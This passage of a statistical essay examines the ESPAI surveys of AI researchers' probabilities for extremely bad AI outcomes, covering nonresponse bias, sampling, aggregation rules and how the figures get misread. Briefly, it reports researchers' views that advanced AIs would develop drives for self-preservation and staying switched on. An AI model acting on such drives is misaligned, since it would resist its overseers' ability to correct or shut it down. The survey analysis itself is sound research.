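| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
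| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

For 2023, 1,607 of the 20,066 e-mails that Grace and colleagues sent failed, and they counted only the working addresses. The 2,052 responses for 2024 include the people invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* leaves those people out.

These rates are not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a normal response rate is not evidence that the respondents are typical, because worried researchers could be more likely to respond even when the overall rate is normal.

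Simple arithmetic shows how much the missing answers could matter. Write r for the response rate, m for the mean among respondents and u for the unknown mean among everyone else. The mean of all the people invited is then

M = r × m + (1 − r) × u

For "extremely bad" in 2023, r is about 15% and m is 9%. If every non-respondent would have answered 0%, the mean for all the people invited would be

0.15 × 9% + 0.85 × 0% = 1.35%

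If every non-respondent would have answered 100%, it would be

0.15 × 9% + 0.85 × 100% = 86.35%

If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, the mean for everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 1.35% to 86.35%. The gap between these bounds, in percentage points, equals the percentage of invitees who didn't respond, which was 85% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. The sampling error of less than one point doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the respondents were a random sample.

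More than half of the people invited are missing from the sample, so in the worst case the median among everyone invited could be as low as 0% or as high as 100%. Of those who responded, 58% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, but the share among everyone invited could be as low as 8.7% or as high as 93.7%.

It is implausible that 15,000 researchers all think disaster is impossible, or that they all think it is certain, so more realistic values for u, the non-respondents' mean, give a much narrower range. If u were 3%, the mean for everyone would be 3.9%, and if u were 15%, it would be 14.1%. A useful estimate of the overall mean therefore depends on how much the non-respondents are likely to differ from the respondents.

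Even moderate differences in response rates could have a large effect on the mean. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 800 believe the risk is 2% and 200 believe it is 60%. If 12.5% of the first group and 25% of the second respond, 100 people answer 2% and 50 answer 60%. The overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023. The mean answer is 21.3%, but it would be 13.6% if everyone invited had responded.

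### Why the organisers think the bias is small

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that most people decided whether to take part without knowing that the survey would ask about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". But it also named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so some people could have guessed. Grace says that members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to respond. A handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation.

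Very few people quit after seeing the questions. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction appeared only on the third. Even if all 492 had put 0% on "extremely bad", its mean probability would have fallen only from 9% to 7.6%.

The 2022 round did worse on this point. Only 73% of its participants finished, and 559 of the 738 answered the five-category question. Even under the extreme assumption that the missing 179 would all have answered 0%, the mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%, which is still above the 9% of 2023. People dropping out therefore can't explain the whole fall between the two years.

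Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

These gaps in the sample probably had little effect on the answers about extreme outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both industry and academia. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. If women's mean for "extremely bad" were five points lower than men's, weighting women's answers to match their share of those invited would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median on the direct extinction questions (10% instead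 of 5%), so including more of them would probably raise the result.

Seniority made little difference either. Among authors with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all participants. Among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, the share was 48%.

This kind of comparison covers only characteristics that someone can look up, such as age, country and seniority. It can't show whether academics who were worried about AI were more likely to respond than otherwise similar academics who weren't. The best evidence on that is how much people had thought about the subject before the survey.

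Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Grace takes this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. People who had thought little or very little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it, and Grace points out that their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 5%, the same as the whole sample's.

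The five-category question gives the same result. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% both for those who had thought more and for those who had thought less, although another published table conflicts with the median for those who had thought more.

The distribution of the answers supports Grace's claim about the median. In 2023, 42% of respondents put less than 5% on "extremely bad". Even if all of the 10.3% who had thought a great deal had answered 5% or more, removing them would raise the share of respondents below 5% to only 47%, so the median would still be 5%.

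A wider bias could change the median. If everyone who put at least 10% on "extremely bad" was about 1.7 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the median among all those invited would be below 5%. That would be a strong effect for an invitation that didn't mention risk, but it is far smaller than the differences assumed in the worst case.

Grace's argument is less helpful for the mean, because Grace and colleagues report medians, but not means, by how much respondents had thought about the question beforehand. If the 10.3% who had thought a great deal gave an average of 30%, the mean for everyone else would be 6.6%, compared with 9% for the whole sample. The 30% is a guess, which anyone with the public data could replace with the real figure.

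People can also decline to take part because they dislike the subject. Dietterich did so in 2023 after reading the questions, and Grace knows of a few others. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Of the 12 who used it, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of other problems. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to estimate how common this is.

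Surveys by other teams help check whether AI Impacts attracts unusually worried people. In 2022, one team asked authors in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed. However, only 327 people out of a target population of 6,323 took part, so these respondents may also have been unusually worried. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a better response rate than ESPAI and a lower median for "extremely bad" (2%), but it gave new participants a different definition of HLMI.

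Grace suggests that offering some invitees much more than $50 would be a better test. If the larger payment brought in many more people and their answers matched the rest, the case that the bias is small would be considerably stronger. For now, a massive bias looks unlikely, but bias could plausibly have shifted the mean by a few points.

### Staff at the leading AI companies

Paying respondents does not bring in people who were never invited. ESPAI invites researchers who have recently published at certain conferences or in a certain journal, but the leading AI companies have become less willing to publish there. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey therefore think employees of these companies were probably under-represented.

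It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the mean. These employees see the most advanced systems before anyone else, which could make them more worried or more confident. People who consider the work too dangerous may never take such a job, and the employees have a financial interest in its success. Field's industry participants agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, but there seem to have been only 14 of them, and they may not have worked at leading AI companies.

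The effect would be modest unless the employees' views were very different from everyone else's. Suppose employees should make up 10% of the sample but make up only 2%. If their mean is 30% and everyone else's is 18%, correcting their share raises the overall mean from 18.2% to 19.2%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel deliberately recruits such people. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of highly cited scientists, prominent economists, policy experts and "key technical staff at frontier AI companies", chosen because policymakers would be most likely to consult them. The panel includes people with each kind of knowledge, but the organisers have to decide how many of each to invite. That choice partly determines the mean, as it did in Nordhaus's survey.

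### Which expertise is relevant

Any definition of an expert leaves out some views. Saeri and colleagues wanted people who knew about harms from AI, so their Delphi study required either at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or at least three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who choose to study harm may know more about harm, but many of them presumably chose it because they were already worried.

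ESPAI's sample may lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to achieve little, or to do great harm, have less reason to make a career of building it, so this bias would remain even if every researcher answered the survey.

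Optimism about what AI can do is also different from optimism about its effects. A researcher who expects HLMI soon may think it will be wonderful or catastrophic, while one who expects progress to stall may consider both extremes unlikely. A sample with too many researchers who expect rapid progress could therefore have higher mean probabilities for both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes.

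People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know the arguments about its risks. In Field's survey, 63% of participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23).

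Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The link could also run the other way, because people who are worried have more reason to read about the subject. Participants may have considered an idea without knowing the technical term for it, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Their views hardly changed after Field gave them a short text about AI risk, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

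Superforecasters have a different advantage, a record of accurate forecasts that most AI researchers lack. Grace and colleagues note that experts have often forecast poorly even in their own subjects. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months or years. Nobody has a record of forecasting how a new technology will affect humanity in the long run, which limits how far anyone can weight the answers by past accuracy.

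To answer the five-category question, respondents have to judge what HLMI could do, how companies and governments would use it, whether the economy and political institutions could adapt, and how good or bad the result would be. AI researchers have special knowledge mainly of the first. For the others, they rely on roughly the same general knowledge as other educated people, and surveying ten times as many AI researchers would not supply what an economist, a historian or a specialist in nuclear strategy might add.

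## Other ways of combining the answers, and when the mean is the right one

Someone has to choose a rule for combining the experts' answers into one number. For the ten invented answers used earlier (0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%), four common rules give results ranging from 2.7% to 15.9%.

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by ten | 15.9% |
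| Median | Take the midpoint of the fifth and sixth answers | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers and average the other eight | 9.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the logarithms of the odds, reading 0% as 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | The same, reading 0% as 0.0001% | 2.7% |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. For each answer pᵢ, the odds are oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

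O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O / (1 + O)

Under this rule, the effect of changing an answer depends on the ratio of the new odds to the old, whereas for the mean it depends on the difference between the two probabilities. If a researcher moves from 1% down to 0.1%, the pooled odds fall by the same factor that a move from 1% up to about 9% would raise them. In a group of ten, the move down to 0.1% lowers the mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

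Under the geometric rule, one person who answers 0% forces the result to 0%, even if the other nine answer 90%, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The analyst has to replace the zero with a small number, and the answer gives no basis for choosing that number. A quarter of the answers on "extremely bad" in the 2022 ESPAI were 0%, and replacing them with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% would divide the pooled odds by more than five.

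### Merging categories and adding evidence

With the mean, an analyst can merge categories before or after averaging and get the same result. If aᵢ and bᵢ are respondent i's probabilities for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", and wᵢ is the respondent's weight, then

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ) = Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ wᵢbᵢ

The geometric rule can give different results depending on whether categories are merged before or after the experts' answers are combined. For more than two categories, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the probabilities in each category and rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose one expert puts 1% on "extremely bad", 49% on "on balance bad" and 50% on everything else, and another expert swaps the first two figures. Both put 50% on a bad result, so merging the two bad categories first gives 50%. Merging them afterwards gives 22%, because the rule gives each of them about 11%.

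A theorem from 1981 shows that, with three or more possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules that always give the same result whether categories are merged before or after the experts' answers are combined, provided the rule also gives 0% to anything that every expert puts at 0%. This is an advantage for a survey whose categories have arbitrary boundaries. But experts' answers can still depend on how the form divides the outcomes (partition dependence), so they would probably have changed if AI Impacts had merged the two bad categories on the form.

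The mean does worse when new evidence arrives. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the rules that statisticians had proposed for pooling opinions. One requirement in this literature is that, when all the experts see the same new evidence, it should make no difference whether they update before or after the analyst combines their probabilities. The geometric rule meets this requirement. If the evidence is L times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, every expert multiplies their odds by L, which multiplies the pooled odds by L too:

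((L × o₁) × … × (L × oₙ))^(1/n) = L × (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

With the mean, the result can depend on whether the analyst averages before or after learning new evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) shows this with two coins. One expert gives each coin a 1/3 chance of landing heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the flips independent. The first coin lands heads. Neither expert changes their view of the second coin, so averaging after the flip gives it a 1/2 chance of heads. Averaging before the flip gives "heads, heads" a probability of 5/18 and "heads, tails" 4/18, so once the first coin lands heads, the second has a 5/9 chance of heads.

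Easwaran and colleagues count this against averaging, but 5/9 is the better answer for someone who thinks one of the two experts is right and can't tell which. Heads is twice as likely if the second expert is right, so seeing heads should raise the chance that this expert is right from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance of heads on the second coin is then 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3, which is 5/9. The mistake is to go back to equal weights after the first coin lands. ESPAI similarly weights everyone equally in every round, regardless of how their earlier predictions turned out.

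### A poorly calibrated mean of well-calibrated experts

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that a weighted average of two or more different, well-calibrated forecasts is never well calibrated. For example, suppose an event occurs exactly when two fair coins both land heads. Two experts each see a different coin, and each says 50% if that coin landed heads and 0% if it landed tails.

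| First coin | Second coin | First expert | Second expert | Mean | Does the event occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | 50% | 0% | 25% | No |
| Tails | Heads | 0% | 50% | 25% | No |
| Tails | Tails | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

Both experts are perfectly calibrated, since the event occurs half the time when they say 50% and never when they say 0%. Their mean is not calibrated, because the event always occurs when it is 50% and never occurs when it is 25%. The geometric rule is correct in the two cases where the coins differ, because the expert who says 0% is right. But when both coins land heads, it gives 50%, like the mean, even though the event is certain.

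Forecasts of quantities, such as the year when HLMI will arrive, have the same problem. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) works through a case with three equally good forecasters. The pooled forecast has an expected variance of 4.16, but the expected squared error of its central estimate is only 2.83, so the variance is about one and a half times what it should be. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) warns of the same excess spread from combining two calibrated predictions of when a weather event will happen.

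One remedy, used by Ranjan and Gneiting, is to pass the average through a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes another, the "trimmed opinion pool", which leaves out some of the forecasts before averaging. Most applications still use the linear pool, according to earlier research that *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites. Part of the reason must be that the linear pool is simple and that fitting anything more elaborate requires past outcomes.

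### Extremizing

If averages are too cautious, an analyst can push them further from the middle, which forecasters call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. When a is 1, nothing changes. When a is 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%, and the 15.9% from the ten answers becomes 1.5%.

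Baron and colleagues give two reasons for doing this. The first is that random errors pull the mean towards the middle of the scale, as with the mistakes near zero described earlier, but do not affect the median. The second applies to both the mean and the median. Sensible forecasters know that they are missing some of the evidence, so they give a less extreme number. If everyone says 60% and each has a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

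The formula moves probabilities away from 50%, but 50% is often the wrong starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that an analyst should move the average away from the probability that everyone would have given before seeing any particular evidence. The average counts this starting probability once for every expert, when it should count only once.

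Suppose two experts on loans both start from a default rate of 10%, and give that figure as much weight as they would give two observed loans. Each then examines two loans of a new type and finds that one has defaulted. Each expert's estimate for the next loan is

(0.2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 30%

If they examined different loans, someone who had seen all four would say

(0.2 + 2) / (2 + 4) = 37%

The mean of 30% is too low, and the correction moves it towards 50%. But if both experts examined the same two loans, there is no further evidence to add and 30% is right. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when experts share information that the decision-maker lacks, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average. According to the abstract of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the right amount of extremizing also depends on how much the forecasters' information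 overlaps.

For ESPAI, an analyst would have to guess both the starting point and the overlap. The table below takes the 2023 mean of 9% for "extremely bad" and multiplies its distance in log odds from each of three possible starting points by 2.5.

| Starting point | Possible reason for choosing it | 9% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Two possibilities, extremely bad or not | 0.3% |
| 20% | Five categories with equal shares | 2.4% |
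| 1% | Catastrophes on this scale are rare | 75% |

None of these results is a serious estimate. AI researchers read many of the same papers and follow the same news, so a factor of 2.5 is almost certainly too large for them. But even a small correction could go in either direction, and we can't tell from the survey which direction is right.

### Weighting by past accuracy

An analyst can give more weight to the better forecasters instead of adjusting the average. Cooke (2007) describes structured expert judgment, which aims to treat experts' answers as scientific data and combine them under transparent rules. In his method, experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst knows or can find out. The analyst then calculates how likely each expert's record of hits and misses would be if the ranges were well calibrated. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value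 only four times out of ten gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly or worse only about once in 7,000 tries. Experts who give narrow ranges get extra weight, because anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ones.

Weights can change a result as much as the choice of rule. If the researcher who answered 2% had earned half the total weight, and the other nine shared the rest equally, the weighted mean of the ten answers would be 9.7%, compared with 15.9% under equal weights.

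A short forecasting record may be mostly luck, especially for rare events. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose each of five unrelated events has a 5% chance of happening. There is a 77% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time beats one who correctly said 5%.

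Five scored questions is a realistic track record for a forecaster. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) takes thirty forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament and tests how the mean and the median change when only the ten or twenty most promising forecasts are kept. One way it picks them is by past accuracy. The main analysis requires a forecaster to have at least five scored questions from the previous season, and a stricter analysis requires at least ten.

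Competitors also improve. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reports that its author won a World Cup prediction tournament in 2010 with back-of-the-envelope estimates, then did much worse once others began using data from football's governing bodies.

An organiser could give more weight to AI researchers whose past forecasts of milestones, such as AI reaching a given level in a game or an exam, were more accurate. That would probably improve a forecast of the next milestone, but it might do little to improve the answers about the long run, which depend on much besides AI's abilities.

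### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Baron and colleagues tested extremizing on forecasts from a tournament in which 1,973 people predicted international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they split the forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half, based on self-ratings. They then found the value of a that gave the best average Brier score for each half.

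| Forecasters | Rule | Best value of a | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

In both groups, the median was more accurate than the mean before extremizing but less accurate after it. The less expert half had the best score of all after extremizing. That fits the theory, because people who each know a little about different things have the most to gain from combining what they know. However, Baron and colleagues chose each value of the extremizing parameter a using the same questions they scored, which makes the extremized results look better than they should.

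Other comparisons also favour working with odds. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues, 2014) corrected individual forecasts for systematic errors and then averaged them in log odds. This method's Brier score was 26.7% better than a simple average's, and it did better on 86% of the questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) developed a log-odds rule with a single adjustable value and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

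One advantage of averaging log odds is that a few uninformative answers of 50% distort the result less than they distort the mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines repeated runs of an AI forecasting system. If the correct runs give about 95% and one run in five fails and returns 50%, the mean drops by about 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by about 4. Similarly, if four out of five survey respondents believe 5% and the fifth writes 50% to mean "no idea", the mean is 14% and the log-odds average is 8.7%.

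These results are good evidence about elections and similar events, but little evidence about which rule suits ESPAI. The questions in Baron and colleagues' tournament were open for 56 days on average, so forecasters could follow the news and see how their earlier forecasts had turned out. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on the long-run effects of HLMI. The best value of a also depends on the questions and the forecasters. Baron and colleagues later found cases where it was below 1, presumably because the forecasters had been far too confident, and extremizing would have made those averages worse.

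Even within their tournament, the best value varied widely between questions. When the result was very surprising, the best value was negative, so the best correction moved the average to the other side of 50%. A value of around 2.5 worked well across 80 questions because most results were less surprising than that. The five-category question is about a single future, and no analyst can know in advance whether that future will be very surprising.

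The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related objection that extremizing adds a number the analyst is free to choose, and a value that looks best in hindsight may not be best for new questions. Lichtendahl and colleagues could estimate their number from large sets of loans and used cars whose outcomes were known. A survey about the long run has no such data, so a more complicated rule gives the analyst more ways to influence the result but no way to check it.

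The mean does have one guarantee that holds without past data. For a yes-or-no event, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and write p̄ for the mean. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − y)² − (p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the individuals' average Brier score minus the Brier score of their mean. The right side measures their disagreement and can't be negative, so the mean always scores at least as well as the individuals do on average. For the ten answers, the mean's advantage is 0.059, whether or not the disaster happens.

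This guarantee doesn't make the mean the best rule. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that a single forecast can still beat the mean by chance. The median of the ten answers can also beat it, and has the better expected score if the true chance of the disaster is 5%. The mean has the better expected score only if the true chance is above about 10.5%, halfway between the median and the mean, and nobody knows whether it is.

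### The best case for the mean

The strongest reason to use the mean comes from making decisions. Suppose a government believes that one of the ten researchers has the right probability, and has no idea which one. It should give each of them a 1/10 chance of being right, so its own probability of disaster is

(1/10 × 0%) + (1/10 × 1%) + … + (1/10 × 80%) = 15.9%

This is the mean, and here it follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Romeijn, in *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling*, similarly interprets the weights as expressing what the decision-maker believes about the experts.

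The government's expected loss also depends on the mean. If a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a precaution that prevents it costs 100, doing nothing has an expected cost of 159, so the precaution is worthwhile. A government that used the median would put the expected cost at 50 and do nothing. The median does not reflect how high the two most worried researchers' answers are, so it is a poor guide when being wrong about those answers would be very expensive.

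The argument works only if exactly one researcher is right and each is equally likely to be that one. In the example with two coins and an event that needs two heads, both experts gave the best possible probability based on what they had seen, but the mean was still wrong in three cases out of four. The government should have combined their evidence instead of taking the mean, which wasted it because averaging amounts to choosing between the experts at random.

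Shared evidence causes the opposite problem, because researchers who got their view from the same source are not separate candidates for being right. Suppose the eight lowest of the ten answers, which average 4.9%, come from people repeating one argument they heard at a conference. If the government counts them as one view and the other two researchers as two more, the mean rises from 15.9% to 41.6%. If instead the two highest answers come from people who read the same essay, there are nine separate views and the mean falls to 11%. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* offers a formal model for sources that depend on one another, but using such a model requires knowing how strong the dependence is, and an analyst can't learn that from ESPAI's answers.

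The researchers could also all be wrong because of an error they share. If w is the probability of this and q is the chance of disaster in that case, the government's probability becomes

P = w × q + (1 − w) × p̄

Suppose the chance of a shared error, w, is 30%, and q is the probability of the outcome if there is such an error. An estimate of 15.9% then becomes 11.4% if q is 1% and 26.1% if q is 50%. The published answers don't contain enough information to determine w or q.

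The case for the mean is therefore strongest when experts have seen roughly the same evidence but interpret it differently, and the decision-maker has no reason to prefer one interpretation. This may be true of AI researchers' views about the long run, since they have much the same public evidence and seem to disagree largely about what it implies. But a reader who finds one side's arguments more convincing has a reason to give that side more weight.

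### Averaging or updating

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of how people should change their own probability when they learn someone else's. Many have considered splitting the difference. Easwaran and colleagues object that the result depends on the order of conversations. Someone at 30% who meets a person at 50% moves to 40%, and then to 60% after meeting a person at 80%. Meeting the same two people in the opposite order leads to 52.5%, and averaging all three probabilities at once gives 53.3%. A survey organiser avoids this problem by averaging all the answers at once, but a reader who averages their own view with each new survey does not, because the latest survey always gets half the weight.

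An average also can't be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in the group. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct and a colleague, working independently, is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but the colleague's answer is further evidence that the dose is correct, so the doctor should become more confident.

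Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead, a rule they call Upco. For two people with probabilities p and q, the result is

P = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The doctor's confidence rises to 99.9%. According to the abstract of *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when the opinions are about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, and laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

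Upco gives absurd results when applied to a survey of people with overlapping evidence. If two people both put the chance of rolling a six at 1/6, they agree for the same reason, and neither should change their estimate. The basic rule multiplies their odds of 1 to 5, which gives 1 to 25. For the ten answers about disaster, it gives odds of about 1 in 3 trillion, with 0% treated as 0.1%. But Easwaran and colleagues present the basic rule only as a shortcut for people with independent evidence and equal reliability, and they suggest modified versions for people who share background knowledge.

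They instead endorse Bayesian updating as the standard, which means treating other people's opinions like any other evidence. A reader would ask how much more likely the researchers would be to give these answers if an extremely bad outcome were coming than if it weren't. Suppose the reader starts at 2% and thinks the answers are 1.5 times as likely if such an outcome is coming. The reader's odds then rise from 1 to 49 to 1.5 to 49, a probability of about 3%. With the same ratio, a reader who starts at 20% would reach about 27%. Both readers take the survey seriously without having to adopt the researchers' 9%.

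This method is right in principle but very hard to use in practice. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that with just two claims and two peers who answer in steps of 10%, a person would need opinions on more than 300,000 combinations. Nobody has considered views about how 2,704 researchers would answer in each possible future. The mean is a reasonable shortcut for a reader with few opinions of their own about AI. A reader who has studied the subject has less reason to replace their own probability with it.

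### Leaving the answers uncombined

Some analysts think divided answers should stay separate. Keith (1996) wrote *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* as part of a debate about climate change, where experts sometimes disagree about how the climate system works. He objects to averaging because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If four fifths of a panel accept one theory and the rest accept another, an equal-weight average treats the first theory as if it had an 80% chance of being true. He would have analysts first find out whether the disagreement affects the decision.

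Decisions often don't depend on the average. In the earlier panel, 80 researchers put the risk at 2% and 20 put it at 60%. All of their estimates justify a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, and none justifies one that is worthwhile only above 70%, so the average adds nothing in either case. It matters only for precautions whose threshold lies between 2% and 60%. For those, the decision depends on which group is right, and a government that sees only the mean of 13.6% doesn't learn that.

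The government still has to decide, and its decision implies a weight for each group. For the earlier safety measure, which is worthwhile only above a risk of 10%, adoption makes sense when

2% × (1 − s) + 60% × s > 10%

where s is the probability that the worried group is right. This works out at s greater than about 14%. The worried group makes up 20% of the panel, but the government doesn't have to use that figure. It can ask both groups for their reasons and judge whether the worried group has at least a one in seven chance of being right.

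## What the published figures can and cannot tell a reader

Most readers see only the few survey figures that a report or newspaper prints, not the individual answers. These figures measure different things, as the main ones from ESPAI 2023 show.

| Figure from ESPAI 2023 | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% | How much probability did respondents give this outcome on average? |
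| The median for "extremely bad" was 5% | What did the respondent in the middle answer? |
| 38% gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | How many respondents put the risk at or above a chosen level? |
| 68% found good outcomes likelier than bad ones | How many respondents are optimistic on balance? |
| The middle half of the answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 points | How far apart are respondents, ignoring the highest and lowest quarters? |
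| The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both industry and academia | Does the middle answer differ between groups? |
| A chart of 800 individual answers | Which probabilities did the same person give to different outcomes? |

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of this group still gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. Those who did make up about a third of all respondents, and they are included in the 58% of the whole sample who gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. One newspaper could report that most researchers are optimistic about AI and another that most see a real chance of catastrophe, and both would partly be describing the same people. The other 32% weren't all pessimists, because they include anyone who thought good and bad outcomes equally likely.

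The share of respondents reported depends on the probability chosen as the threshold and, because so many answers are round numbers, on whether people who gave exactly that probability are counted. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues write that up to 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but later in the paper they write "greater than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right, because the 51% comes from the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%, and the median would have been higher if more than half the answers had been above 10%.

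Equal medians don't show that two groups agree. The general extinction question and the version with a 100-year limit both had a median of 5%, but 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on one and 41% did on the other. Industry and academic researchers could differ by just as much and still have the same median for "extremely bad".

The chart is the only figure in the table that keeps each person's five probabilities together. It shows 800 responses that Grace and colleagues picked at random and sorted by overall optimism. Many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, which a reader couldn't learn from the means or medians.

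Readers may also mistake the share of people who name a risk as their main concern for the probability of that risk. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. As Portfolio points out, this doesn't contradict ESPAI, because someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other problems. Even within one panel, a risk can rank differently by concern and by severity. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to choose three top concerns, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 risks, but it ranked 20th by severity.

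### Changes between survey years

ESPAI invites recent authors each time, so its respondents differ from year to year. A change in the figures therefore doesn't show that any particular researcher changed their mind.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If those who answered below 10% gave 2% on average in both years, the rest averaged 27% in 2022 and 20% in 2023. On that assumption, the smaller share of high answers and the lower average among them each account for about half of the fall in the mean.

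Chance is an unlikely explanation. Percentages with a mean of m can't have a standard deviation above √(m × (100 − m)), which is 34.7 points for a mean of 14% and 28.6 points for a mean of 9%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the difference is therefore at most

√(34.7² / 559 + 28.6² / 2,704) = 1.6 points

The fall was about three times as large.

AI Impacts also added four publication venues in 2023, so it was sampling a different population. Authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the only venues in 2022, made up 58% of the 2023 participants. If their mean had still been 14%, everyone else's mean would have had to be about 2% to bring the total down to 9%:

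0.58 × 14% + 0.42 × 2% = 9%

But Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original venues had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The wider pool may have contributed a little to the fall, but it can't be the main cause.

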